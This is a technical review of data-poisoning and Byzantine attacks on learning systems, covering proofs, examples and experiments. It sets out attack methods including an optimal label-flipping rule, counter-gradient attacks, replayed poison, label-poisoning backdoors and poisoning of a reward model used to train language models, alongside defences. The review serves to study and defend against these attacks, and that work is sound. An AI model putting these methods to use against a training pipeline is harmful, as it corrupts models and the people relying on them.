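They treat the learner as a Markov process, which means that the next parameters depend only on the current parameters and the next example. With probability $\epsilon$ that example comes from the attacker, and otherwise from honest data. The attacker follows a policy $\pi$, a rule that looks at the current parameters $\theta$ and picks a poisoned example $z$ from a permitted set $\mathcal A$. Let $\Pi(\theta' \mid \theta, z)$ be the resulting probability of each possible next value $\theta'$, let $\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ be the harm at $\theta$, and let $\rho(\pi)$ be the average harm over a very long run. Theorem 1 of the paper states that for any function $\lambda$ that gives each $\theta$ a score,

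$$\rho(\pi)\;\le\;\sup_{\theta,\; z\in\mathcal A}\Big\{\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta)+\mathbb E_{\theta'\sim\Pi(\cdot\mid\theta,z)}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big]-\lambda(\theta)\Big\}.$$

The bound is the largest value, over all choices of parameters and poison, of the current harm plus the expected change in the score. No attacker can cause more harm than that on average.

The proof assumes that the distribution of the parameters eventually settles. From then on the score's expected change is zero, so the average harm equals the average of the expression in braces and can't exceed that expression's largest value. Bose and colleagues obtain this as an instance of weak duality. Finding the best attacker is a linear program (maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints), and every choice of $\lambda$ gives an upper limit on its maximum, though some limits are much tighter than others.

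The mean-estimation example from earlier, which isn't one of the paper's own, shows how such a bound can measure the value of recomputing. Let $e$ be the error of the estimate, and let the harm be $e^2$. Each number comes from the attacker with probability $\epsilon = 0.05$ and must lie within $R = 10$ of the true mean. Honest numbers have variance $\sigma^2 = 1$, and the learning rate is $\eta = 0.01$. With the score $\lambda = e^2/\eta$, the theorem gives

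$$\rho \le (1-\eta)(\epsilon R)^2+\eta\big(\epsilon R^2+(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2\big) = 0.307 .$$

A one-shot attacker who always submits the true mean plus 10 causes an average squared error of 0.279. Recomputing the attack can therefore increase this error by at most about 10%.

Researchers could apply the same subtraction to harder problems, but Bose and colleagues used their bounds to choose safer settings for the learner. For mean estimation in 20 dimensions, they added random noise to each update, shaped the noise using 10 sample distributions, and tested it on 50 others. They report that this defence made the error under attack much smaller. This is surprising because the update is linear, and independent noise can only increase the expected squared error under any poison fixed in advance.

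For images, they trained linear classifiers to separate pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using features from an already trained network. They poisoned between 1% and 5% of the examples, using two attacks that follow the gradient of the current model and one that flips the label of an arbitrary example. The loss always stayed below the bound, as expected. The label-flipping attack doesn't use the model, so these runs could have given a rough comparison of fixed and recomputed poison, but the paper plots only the most damaging attack at each contamination rate.

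In the last experiment, Bose and colleagues trained a linear reward model on human ratings of helpfulness and correctness. Reward models score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. Both the bounds and the attacks showed that poorly chosen learning rates and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) made the reward model much more vulnerable.

### Attackers who adapt but act only once

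Two other lines of theory study attacker powers that are easily confused with recomputing the attack. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) describes an attacker by how early it starts tampering with data and how long it continues. This suits a dataset collected over months, during which an attacker might control one source for a few days. But the learner trains only after collecting the data, so the attacker never sees how the model responds. Bose and colleagues therefore class this attack as one-shot, even though the tampering extends over time.

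Blanc and Valiant, in *Adaptive and Oblivious Statistical Adversaries Are Equivalent* (2024), compare an attacker who sees the actual sample before corrupting it with one who knows only the distribution it came from. They prove that any method that withstands the less informed attacker can be made to withstand the better informed one by collecting a polynomially larger sample and running the method on a random part of it. Their "adaptive" attacker adapts to the data but acts only once, before the learner starts, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who watches the parameters change and submits new poison in response.

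### Recomputing also enlarges the budget

When a learner goes through its data only once, fixed and recomputed attacks can use the same number of poisoned examples. Over many epochs, the recomputed attack uses more. With 40,000 honest images and $\alpha = 0.01$, a fixed attack adds $\tfrac{0.01}{0.99}\times 40{,}000 \approx 404$ images, which the learner sees again in every epoch. An attacker who recomputes at every step supplies about 404 new images per epoch, or about 20,200 over 50 epochs. Poison makes up 1% of what the learner processes in both cases, but about a third of the distinct images when the attack is recomputed.

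The extra images could matter because a network can memorise the ones it sees repeatedly. For a standard classifier, the slope of the loss with respect to the score for an example's given label has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to that label. When the network is guessing among ten classes, the slope is 0.9. Once it has learned a poisoned image well enough to give its label a probability of 0.99, the slope is 0.01, and the image has lost most of its influence. An attacker can avoid this by continually sending new images, even without looking at the model.

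Contamination rates can also hide how concentrated an attack is. Pang and colleagues point out that altering every image for two epochs after 40 clean epochs poisons only 4.76% of the examples the model has processed. A one-shot attacker who poisons 4.76% of a dataset would match that overall rate but could never fill a whole batch.

### Controls that would isolate timing

Several experiments could separate these effects. Each would use the same learner, feasible set, target and share of every batch as the full attack, which recomputes at every step.

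| Control | What the attacker does | What the difference from the full attack measures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal distinct points | Prepares 20,200 images before training; each appears in one batch | The value of seeing the real model during training |
| Limited interventions | Sees the model at only $k$ steps, and each time prepares enough new images to last until the next | How much of that value remains with fewer looks |
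| Replay | Records the images from one full attack and submits them in the same order to a network with a new random start | The value of responding to one particular network |
| Shuffled replay | Submits the recorded images in random order | The combined value of responding to one network and matching the poison to the stage of training |

Replay is the most informative of these because it uses the same images as a successful attack. Feeding them back into the original run, with the same initial weights and the same honest batches, should reproduce the damage exactly, which is a useful check on the software. If the images also ruined a different network, an attacker would not need to read the victim's weights. The attacker could attack its own copy, record the poison and submit it later, provided it could control when each image entered training.

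This comparison would need more than the four runs per setting that Bouaziz and colleagues used. If a live attack succeeded in 75% of runs and its replay in 25%, an experimenter would need roughly 20 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting even that large a difference.

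## Can poisoned data do everything a false gradient can?

A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including harmful data that no search has found, while experiments can only compare attacks that someone has tried. Three theoretical comparisons of false gradients and poisoned data seem to disagree. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) proved that the two attacks are equivalent in certain convex problems. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that the best defences leave about the same error against either attack. But Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that false gradients can make a model generalise strictly worse than poisoned data can.

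These results are compatible because they measure different things. The 2022 theorem is about the model that training finally reaches, the 2024 bounds are about the error that remains even with the best defence, and the 2026 bounds are about how much the model can change when one honest example changes.

### Reaching the same final model

The 2022 theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues concerns the system described earlier, with a personal model $\theta_n$ for each of $N$ users and a common model $\rho$ on the server. Training minimises

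$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal R(\rho,\theta_n),$$

where $\mathcal L_n$ measures how badly a personal model fits its user's data $D_n$, and $\mathcal R$ is the penalty on its distance from the common model. The attacker is a single user who wants to move $\rho$ to a target $\theta^\dagger$.

By Theorem 1 of the paper, a gradient attack can bring the common model to a target if and only if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some dataset puts the minimum of the total loss within $\varepsilon$ of that target. The theorem assumes convex losses, a constant learning rate, and attacker gradients that converge to a fixed vector. It also assumes "local PAC* learning" (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which means that a user who supplies enough honest data will, with high probability, get a personal model close to the one that generated the data,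 whatever the other users submit.

Linear and logistic regression have this property if the loss is summed over a user's examples rather than averaged, so that more data has a stronger effect on the personal model. Deep networks generally don't, partly because swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so there is no single correct set of parameters to recover.

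The proof goes through an intermediate "model attack", in which the attacker holds its personal model at a false value $\tilde\theta$.

1. Suppose a gradient attack converges to the vector $g^\infty$ and the common model settles at $\rho^\infty$. The honest gradients there must sum to $-g^\infty$. The attacker looks for a personal model whose penalty has the gradient $g^\infty$ at that point. If the penalty is $\lambda\lVert\rho-\theta\rVert^2$, the answer is $\tilde\theta = \rho^\infty - g^\infty/(2\lambda)$. All the gradients then cancel at $\rho^\infty$, and because the loss is convex, this point is its minimum.
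2. The attacker generates many examples and labels them as $\tilde\theta$ would. Local PAC* learning ensures that its personal model ends up close to $\tilde\theta$, which keeps the common model close to $\rho^\infty$.

The other direction is easier, since a gradient attacker can always send the gradients that a poisoner's data would produce.

A small example, which is not from the paper, shows the conversion. Ten honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 2. The penalty is $(\rho-\theta)^2$, and the attacker wants to move $\rho$ to 3. The honest gradients at 3 sum to 20, so a gradient attacker has to send −20. A personal model at 13 produces the same gradient, since $2(3-13) = -20$, and the average of ten 2s and one 13 is 3. If the loss on an example with answer $y$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, one example with the answer 33 holds the attacker's personal model at 13,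 because the example's gradient of −20 balances the penalty's gradient of 20.

If the server rejects answers above 5, the attacker's personal model can't exceed 5, and the common model can't exceed $25/11 \approx 2.27$. Local PAC* learning then fails for any model outside the accepted range. The equivalence therefore requires the feasible set to be large enough for data to produce essentially every gradient the server would accept.

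### Is the poisoner in this theorem one-shot?

The poisoner that Farhadkhani and colleagues define is one-shot, and their proof treats it that way. In the appendix, the proof of the second step draws one dataset from $\tilde\theta$ and shows where the minimum of the loss lies when that dataset is included. Bouaziz and colleagues instead describe the equivalence as one in which the attacker can inject data at each iteration. The confusion may arise because the poisoner reports a new gradient in every round, though it computes all of them from the same data.

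The theorem equates an attack that can change at every step with one fixed in advance. This is possible because the minimum of a convex loss doesn't depend on the path training took to reach it. Only the vector the attacker settles on matters, and a suitable dataset can supply that vector from the start. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that never settle, such as those that make training diverge. It also doesn't cover damage that training later repairs.

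A poisoner still has to know which dataset to submit, and the right one depends on the other users' data. In their experiments, Farhadkhani and colleagues obtained this information from a gradient attack. Their counter-gradient attack works out what the other users sent in the last round from the way the common model moved:

$$\hat g_t = \frac{\rho_{t-1}-\rho_t}{\eta_{t-1}} - g_{t-1},$$

where $g_{t-1}$ is the attacker's own last message. The attacker then sends whichever permitted gradient would bring the common model closest to the target if the others repeated themselves.

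An experiment on MNIST had one attacker and ten honest users with 6,000 images each. The attacker's target model labeled each digit as the next one, and 9 as 0. The attack took over the common model when the penalty was the squared distance, but failed with the unsquared distance, which limits the length of every user's gradient.

The researchers turned the successful attack into data by making images for which the false personal model gave every digit almost the same probability. They used such images because labels near the boundary between classes give the most information about where that boundary lies. Against 60,000 honest images, 2,000 of these were enough for the attack to succeed.

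That result is less practical than it sounds. The images had pixel values outside the valid range. A version with valid pixels also worked, but it needed much more data and was tested with only two honest users. Because convergence was slow, the researchers also started training close to the poisoned minimum they expected. The experiment confirms where the minimum lies, but doesn't show that ordinary training would reach it in a reasonable time.

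The researchers also attacked the last layer of a network already trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker supplied the vectors that enter that layer, rather than images. They acknowledge that this isn't quite data poisoning, since a real attacker would have to find images that produce those vectors.

Even where the theorem holds, it unusually lets the attacker, who is one user among many, submit as many examples as it likes. The neural network experiments described earlier fixed the poison's share of each batch and its range of pixel values, so a large gap between the two attacks in those experiments doesn't contradict the theorem's equivalence.

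### The same guarantee from the best defence

The 2022 theorem covers one attacker and a server that adds up the gradients. In their 2024 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues let $f$ of $n$ workers be corrupt, with $f < n/2$, and gave the server a robust aggregator. They asked whether defending against Byzantine workers is excessive if real attackers can only poison data.

Let $Q$ be the average loss of the honest workers and $Q^*$ its minimum. The analysis assumes that gradients change smoothly, and that

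$$\lVert\nabla Q(\theta)\rVert^2 \ge 2\mu\,\big(Q(\theta)-Q^*\big)$$

for some $\mu > 0$, so the slope can vanish only at a minimum. Some non-convex losses meet this condition too. The number $\zeta^2$ limits how much the honest workers' gradients differ from one another on average, and $\sigma^2$ limits the random variation between gradients within one worker's data.

Under data poisoning, no method of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an error below the order of

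$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

Under Byzantine attack, a trimmed mean achieves an error of the same order if each worker sends a running average of its gradients. Preparing for arbitrary messages therefore increases the server's final error by at most a constant factor. The bounds on the number of steps required also match, except for an extra factor in one term of the Byzantine bound. This factor is large when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others.

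The lower bound holds because the server cannot identify the corrupt worker. Suppose four workers hold data with mean 0 and a fifth holds data with mean 4. If the fifth worker is corrupt, the correct mean is 0. If the fifth is honest and one of the others is corrupt, the honest values are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the correct mean is 1. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so its answer must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. The corrupt worker can cause this error using only ordinary-looking data.

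In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues used a similar argument to prove that if $F$ of $N$ users are corrupt, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between honest users. In the five-worker example, an algorithm that answers 0 whenever the honest workers might all agree on 0 can be wrong by 1, which is a quarter of the largest disagreement, 4.

The 2024 lower bound assumes a streaming setting, where each honest worker draws a fresh example from its own distribution in every round. A poisoned worker draws from a false distribution that the attacker chose beforehand. The comparison is again between a one-shot poisoner and a Byzantine worker that can react during training. There is no fixed training set to overfit, because examples keep arriving from the distribution on which the server wants the model to do well.

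Farhadkhani and colleagues also distinguish two ways of spreading poison among workers. A worker's data are "fully poisonous" if the attacker can change all of them, and "partially poisonous" if it can change only some. If $f$ workers are fully poisonous and the attacker can also change $b$ of the $m$ examples at every worker, the best achievable error is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f\,\zeta^2}{n}+\frac{b\,\sigma^2}{m}\right).$$

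Suppose the attacker controls 10% of all examples, with $\mu = 1$, $\zeta^2 = 9$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. Concentrating the poison in a tenth of the workers gives an error of the order of 0.9, while spreading it evenly over all workers gives one of the order of 0.1. When workers hold very different kinds of data, taking over a few of them entirely therefore does more damage than corrupting a little of every worker's data, even at the same contamination rate.

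### How much can one honest example matter?

Boudou and colleagues studied the more common case in which workers collect a fixed training set and reuse it. A model may then have a lower loss on its training data than on new data, and this difference is its generalisation error.

Their tool is uniform stability. Imagine training the same system twice, on honest datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in a single example. The training algorithm $A$ is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every such pair,

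$$\sup_z\; \mathbb E\big[\ell(A(S);z)-\ell(A(S');z)\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example $z$. The expected generalisation error can then be at most $\varepsilon$. The attackers take part in both runs, so a small change in the honest data may also change what they do.

The main results concern convex, smooth losses that are $C$-Lipschitz, meaning that no example's gradient can be longer than $C$. The aggregator, SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging), averages the group of $n-f$ messages whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. With a single parameter, this is the group with the lowest variance.

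The table shows how much instability $f$ corrupt workers add. Each entry omits an unspecified constant and a factor of $\gamma C^2 T$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $T$ is the number of steps. $\Theta$ marks an exact order, $O$ an upper bound and $\Omega$ a lower bound.

| Corrupt workers | Byzantine workers | Poisoned data, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than $n/3$ | $O\big(\sqrt{f/(n-f)}\big)$ | $\Theta\big(f/(n-f)\big)$ |
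| From $n/3$ to a fixed share below half | $\Theta\big(\sqrt{f/(n-f)}\big)$ | $\Theta\big(f/(n-f)\big)$ |
| Close to $n/2$ | $\Omega\big(\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}\big)$ | $\Theta\big(f/(n-f)\big)$ |

For poisoned data, the upper bound comes from following the distance between the two models, $\delta_t = \lVert\theta_t-\theta'_t\rVert$. SMEA may select different groups in the two runs, but each group leaves out only $f$ workers, so at most $f$ members of one group are missing from the other. Workers in both groups compute gradients of the same convex losses, and steps along such gradients can't push the models apart if the learning rate is small enough. The unmatched workers can, but each of their gradients has length at most $C$. If every honest worker has $m$ examples, the changed example adds a little more:

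$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t+2\gamma C\,\frac{f+1/m}{n-f}.$$

Adding this up over $T$ steps and multiplying by $C$, the most the loss can change per unit of distance, gives the bound.

A case with three workers shows why poison can come close to this bound. Suppose they send 0, $-C$ and a value just below $C$. SMEA averages the closest pair, which is 0 and the positive value, so $\theta$ moves down. Now suppose the poison stays the same, but one honest example at the first worker changes so that the worker sends a slightly negative gradient instead of 0. The closest pair is then that gradient and $-C$, so $\theta$ moves up.

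Byzantine workers can cause a larger difference. Boudou and colleagues use the loss $z\theta$, whose gradient is always $z$. Suppose that, of 15 workers, five are honest and hold examples equal to $C$, five are honest and hold $-C$, and five are Byzantine. The honest messages have variance $C^2$. If the Byzantine workers send $2C$, they and the five workers at $C$ form a group with variance $C^2/4$. SMEA selects that group and outputs its average, $1.5C$, which is larger than any honest gradient.

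The Byzantine workers also check whether one particular honest example is present. If it is missing, they send an enormous number, SMEA rejects these workers, and the average is almost zero. The two runs then separate by about $1.5\gamma C$ per step. When each worker has many examples, poison fixed in advance could separate the runs by at most about $\gamma C$ per step.

### How large is the gap?

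To show that this instability can cause a real loss of accuracy on new data, Boudou and colleagues constructed a case where one honest worker draws either 0 or $-C$ with equal probability and every other honest worker always draws the same value. The generalisation error in this case equals the instability divided by $4(n-f)$, whichever attack caused it. When at least a third of the workers are corrupt, the ratio of the error under the Byzantine attack to the error under any fixed poison is at least of the order of

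$$\frac{n-f}{\sqrt{f(n-2f)}} .$$

This expression is 2 when a third of the workers are corrupt, 2.1 at 40% and 5.2 at 49%. It grows without limit only as the corrupt share approaches half, so for any fixed share below half, the proven advantage of false gradients is a constant factor. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated the corrupt share in large federated systems at no more than 0.1% of clients.

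Boudou and colleagues also simulated 15 workers with one example each over five steps, with $\gamma = C = 1$ and between one and seven corrupt workers. The generalisation error under poisoning closely followed the theoretical ceiling, which rises from about 0.03 with one poisoned worker to 0.31 with seven. The Byzantine workers looked at one honest worker's first message, then pushed the model up or down with the most extreme value that SMEA would still accept. They caused a larger error than the worst poison did, including when fewer than a third of the workers were corrupt.

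It is not known whether that advantage is more than a constant factor when less than one third of workers are Byzantine. With 1% of workers corrupt, the proven upper bound for Byzantine attacks is about ten times the order of the poisoning bound, but nobody has shown that an attack can reach it. In the construction above, when Byzantine workers make up less than a third, any group that includes them must also include honest values from both sides, so they have to send more moderate messages to be selected. Boudou and colleagues derive a lower bound of order $f/(n-2f)$ for this range, which is less than twice $f/(n-f)$. They conjecture that it is the true order for ordinary gradient descent with SMEA. If they are right, the gap in this range is only a constant factor.

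The researchers list several earlier experiments in which Byzantine attacks reduced test accuracy more than data poisoning did, and argue that weak poisoning methods can't be the only reason. Their theorem shows that a real difference in power can exist, but not how much of the gap in those experiments comes from it. The poisoners in those experiments mostly flipped labels, which is a much narrower attack than choosing any data. For non-convex losses, the researchers compare two upper bounds, which can't prove a gap.

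### Separating the size of the message from its timing

The comparison in the table changes two things at once. The Byzantine workers can send any vector and react during training, while the poisoners must use real examples and choose them in advance. Boudou and colleagues mention both differences when explaining why poisoners can't copy the Byzantine attack. The following derivation, which isn't in their paper, separates the two.

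Let the poisoners choose new data at every step, after seeing the current model. A poisoned worker may now hold different data in the two runs. Three groups of workers affect the distance $\delta_t$ between the models:

- Honest workers selected in both runs can't widen the gap, apart from the changed example, which adds at most $2\gamma C/((n-f)m)$.
- Workers selected in only one run number at most $f$ in each, and every gradient has length at most $C$, so they add at most $2\gamma fC/(n-f)$.
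- Poisoned workers selected in both runs also number at most $f$. Each one's gradients in the two runs can differ by at most $2C$, so together they add at most $2\gamma fC/(n-f)$.

Only the last contribution is new, since poisoned workers with fixed data behaved like the honest ones when both runs selected them. The total is

$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t+2\gamma C\,\frac{2f+1/m}{n-f}.$$

Recomputing therefore at most doubles the attackers' part of the bound, which remains of order $f/(n-f)$. The order can't be lower, because a recomputing poisoner can submit the same data every time. When at least a third of the workers are corrupt, a simpler limit applies. An average of vectors of length at most $C$ also has length at most $C$, so the runs can't separate by more than $2\gamma C$ per step.

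The remaining question is whether Byzantine workers need to react. Suppose there are again 15 workers, but seven are now Byzantine and each honest worker has one example. Four honest workers send $C$ and four send $-C$. The Byzantine workers decide beforehand to send $4C$ at every step.

The seven false messages and one honest $C$ have variance $7\times(3C)^2/64\approx0.98\,C^2$, just below the honest group's variance of $C^2$, so SMEA selects them and outputs their average, $3.625C$. If one honest worker's example changes from $-C$ to 0, the honest group's variance falls to about $0.86\,C^2$, so SMEA selects that group instead and outputs $0.125C$. The two runs separate by $3.5\gamma C$ per step, even though the Byzantine workers observe nothing.

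| Separation per step, with 7 of 15 workers corrupt | Fixed in advance | Recomputed at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | At most $2\gamma C$ | At most $2\gamma C$ |
| Any vector | At least $3.5\gamma C$ | At least $3.5\gamma C$ |

The same construction works for any $f \ge n/3$ if $n-f$ is even. A constant message just below $C\big(1+(n-f)/\sqrt{f(n-2f)}\big)$ separates the runs by nearly $\gamma C\big(1+\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}\big)$ per step, which has the same order as the lower bound for Byzantine workers that react. The gap in rate therefore comes from the unlimited size of false gradients and doesn't require timing.

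Timing does matter if the server uses a plain average. Boudou and colleagues note that fixed poison then adds no instability, because every poisoned worker computes gradients of the same convex loss in both runs. Poisoners who can see the model could submit examples with gradient $C$ in one run and $-C$ in the other, which adds $2\gamma fC/n$ per step. Fixed poison can still move the model far from the right answer, however, because stability only means that it would do so consistently, whichever honest example changed.

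### Making workers prove what they computed

Boudou and colleagues suggest using cryptography to limit Byzantine workers to data poisoning. Each worker would commit to a dataset before training, then give zero-knowledge proofs that its data lie within an allowed range and that its updates are consistent with that dataset. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the server would never see the data. A worker could still commit to bad data, so the server would also need a robust aggregator.

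Such a proof imposes both restrictions from the comparison above, because the worker has to compute real gradients and can't change its data. Under SMEA, requiring real gradients is enough to remove the gap in rate. Workers could therefore commit to new data in every round, as a phone that keeps collecting text might need to. This would increase the attackers' part of the stability bound by at most a factor of two.

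The derivation also suggests a simpler defence that needs no cryptography, because the only property of the poisoned gradients it uses is that none is longer than $C$. A server that knows $C$ could replace every longer message with zero before running SMEA, and the same bound would then hold against Byzantine workers. Honest workers' gradients would be unchanged, since they are never longer than $C$.

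For neural networks, there is often no useful limit of this kind on honest gradients, and a cap low enough to restrain an attacker may shorten honest gradients too. A false gradient within the cap can also point in a direction that no permitted example could produce. To rule out such gradients, the server would have to check how the worker computed the gradient as well as its length.

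## What changes when the attacker may only alter labels?

The data attackers discussed so far could usually choose or edit the inputs. An attacker who can only relabel existing examples has far fewer options. This might be an annotator, or someone who has broken into a labelling tool but can't change the images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so relabelling one image can produce only ten different gradients at the current model. An attacker who may also edit the image has 3,072 values to adjust.

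An attacker who can only alter labels can still carry out an integrity attack. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers by corrupting 2% of the labels. The backdoor worked 99.4% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8%. Lowering overall accuracy is harder, as it was for the one-shot poisoners described earlier.

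*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025, since revised) studies how much harm an availability attack can do by only flipping labels. The attacker controls a share $k$ of each batch (its write access) and may change the labels of at most a share $b$ of the examples it controls, so the global flipping rate is $\rho = kb$. With $k = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, the attacker can choose among half the examples in the batch and relabel up to 5% of the whole batch. It sees the current model and the honest gradients and chooses the labels afresh each round, so it is as strong in knowledge and timing as any attacker in this comparison.

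Their pseudocode draws the controlled examples at random from each new batch, so the attacker is not limited to a fixed subset of the dataset. Even at $k = 0.05$, the attacker would control almost every training example at some point during the 200 epochs.

### Choosing which labels to flip

The attack comes from softmax regression, a linear classifier with one weight vector $w_c$ for each class. The classifier gives class $c$ the probability

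$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top x)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top x)},$$

and the loss on an example with label $y$ is $-\log p_y(x)$. The gradient with respect to $w_c$ is

$$\nabla_{w_c} L = \big(p_c(x) - \mathbf 1[y = c]\big)\,x ,$$

where $\mathbf 1[y=c]$ is 1 if the label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. The probabilities depend only on the input and the model. Changing the label from $y$ to $c$ therefore does just two things to the gradient: it adds $x$ to the part for class $y$ and subtracts $x$ from the part for class $c$.

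Let $G$ be the average gradient of a batch of $N$ correctly labelled examples, and $g$ the average gradient after the attacker's changes. The attacker tries to minimize the inner product $\langle G, g\rangle$. At a small learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the loss on the correctly labelled batch by about $-\eta\langle G, g\rangle$, so a smaller positive inner product reduces the loss less, and a negative one increases it.

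Write $G_c$ for the part of $G$ that belongs to class $c$, and give each possible label the score $s_c = G_c^\top x$. Relabelling an example from $y$ to $c$ lowers the inner product by

$$\frac{s_c - s_y}{N}.$$

An example's contribution doesn't depend on the other examples' labels, so the attacker can consider each example separately. For each example it controls, it finds the label with the highest score and calculates the gain over the correct label. It then flips the labels of the examples with the largest positive gains until it uses up its budget.

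Here are invented scores for three controlled examples in a batch of ten.

| Example | Correct label | Score, class 1 | Score, class 2 | Score, class 3 | Best label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.1 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 3 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the inner product is 0.20 before any flips. An attacker with one flip relabels A as class 3, which lowers the inner product to 0.09. With a second flip, it also relabels B as class 1, which lowers the inner product to 0.06. It leaves C alone even if it has a third flip, because either wrong label for C would raise the inner product. An attacker who picked one of these examples and a wrong label at random would lower the inner product by only 0.015 on average.

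El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this rule is optimal, but only for the inner product in a single round when the server takes a plain average. They don't prove that it produces the lowest final accuracy. An attacker might do better by accepting a smaller gain in one round to prepare for later ones, as the successful attackers did in Zhang and colleagues' cluster experiment.

The formulas also limit what any label flipper can do to this classifier. If every input has length 1, as in these experiments, flipping one label changes that example's gradient by a vector of length $\sqrt2$. Flipping a share $\rho$ of the batch therefore moves the average by at most $\sqrt2\,\rho$, and

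$$\langle G, g\rangle \;\ge\; \lVert G\rVert\,\big(\lVert G\rVert - \sqrt2\,\rho\big).$$

At $\rho = 0.05$, each step makes some progress on the batch, whichever labels the attacker alters, until the clean gradient is shorter than about 0.071. Below that length, the attacker can make a step set the learner back.

### Wider access or more flips?

If the attacker in the table controlled only B and C, it could gain at most 0.3 with one flip. If it also controlled A, it could gain 1.1 while still changing one label in ten. Wider access never reduces the best gain available in a single round, because the attacker can ignore the extra examples.

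The benefit of choosing which labels to flip depends on how much the gains vary. Suppose the gains are normally distributed and the attacker may flip 50 labels in a batch of 1,000. If it controls only 50 examples, it has to flip all of them to reach that limit, so its gain per flip is average. If it controls 500, it can flip the best tenth, whose gains average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Controlling all 1,000 raises this only to 2.1, so control of half the batch already provides most of the benefit.

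To test this, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi varied $k$ and $b$ separately on a simple task, distinguishing the handwritten digits 0 and 1. At the same global rate, wider access often did more damage than flipping a larger share of a narrower set. They also observed that raising $b$ had little effect when $k$ was small. This is weaker evidence, because a small $k$ also limits the total number of flips. An attacker with access to 5% of the batch can't flip more than 5% of the labels.

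### How much damage did the flips do?

The main experiments compared optimised label flips with an equal number of random flips. They used all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the data split evenly at random across workers and six runs per setting. Under a plain average, the optimised flips generally lowered accuracy more than the random ones did, and changing even a small fraction of the labels had a measurable effect.

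The attack also worked on a two-layer network. To apply the rule there, the attacker can treat the hidden layer's outputs as the inputs to a softmax regression. The optimality proof doesn't carry over, because flipping a label also changes the earlier layer's gradients, which the rule doesn't account for.

Scaling the inputs to equal length probably made the advantage of optimised flips over random ones clearer. Without scaling, examples with large inputs can dominate the ranking even if their gradients don't point in a harmful direction. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi note that this can shrink the advantage.

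With scaled inputs, gradients computed from flipped labels were on average only 0.04% to 2.8% longer than honest ones, depending on the dataset and model. A server that shortens or rejects unusually long updates would therefore do little against this attack. It might still detect the flips from the gradients' direction, which a comparison of average lengths doesn't test.

The researchers then replaced the average with a coordinate-wise median or a trimmed mean, but kept the flipping rule designed for averaging. The flips still lowered the two-layer network's accuracy on both datasets, and by more than random flips did. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that part of the effect survives the aggregator because the poisoned gradients come from real images with permitted labels, and so stay close enough to the honest ones.

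### Is 5% of the labels the same budget as 5% of the workers?

In the same experiments, label flipping did almost as much damage as Little is Enough, the attack that shifts each coordinate by a multiple of its standard deviation. This would be a remarkable result for an attacker who can't change the images, but it depends on how the experiment equates the two attacks' budgets.

The comparison matches the share of flipped labels with the share of malicious workers. At $\rho = 0.05$, the gradient attacker controls 5 of 100 workers and can use only their messages. The label flipper changes 5% of the labels but may choose them from a much larger share of the data, for example by holding half of each batch and flipping a tenth of those labels. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report the product $kb$ for this comparison, and a value of 0.05 can describe an attacker who holds anywhere from 5% to all of the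 data.

A robust aggregator's output also depends on how many messages are corrupted, and that number can differ between attacks with the same $\rho$. Suppose each of 100 workers computes a gradient from 16 examples, and the attacker flips 5% of all labels at random positions. About 56% of the workers would have at least one flipped label, since $1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$. Most of the median's inputs would be slightly corrupted, whereas under the gradient attack five would be badly corrupted. If all the flips were in five workers' data, the two attacks would be much more alike.

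Batch sizes may differ too. The general setup uses batches of 64, while the Little is Enough runs use batches of 1,600, divided among 100 workers. If the label-flipping runs used batches of 64, their models took 25 times as many steps over the same number of epochs, so the two sets of accuracies come from models that were trained differently.

The strength of the gradient attack also needs checking. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi always shift the false message by three standard deviations, against the sign of the honest average in each coordinate. In the original attack, Baruch and colleagues calculate the number of standard deviations from the total number of workers and the number that are corrupt. With 24 corrupt workers out of 50, it is 1.75. The same formula gives about 0.1 with 5 corrupt workers out of 100 and 1.55 with 45.

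Using 3 instead doesn't weaken the attack on a median, because moving the false values further out can never reduce the shift, but it adds little. If the honest values are normally distributed, five false messages among 100 move the median by about 0.07 standard deviations and 45 move it by about 1.3, however extreme the false values are.

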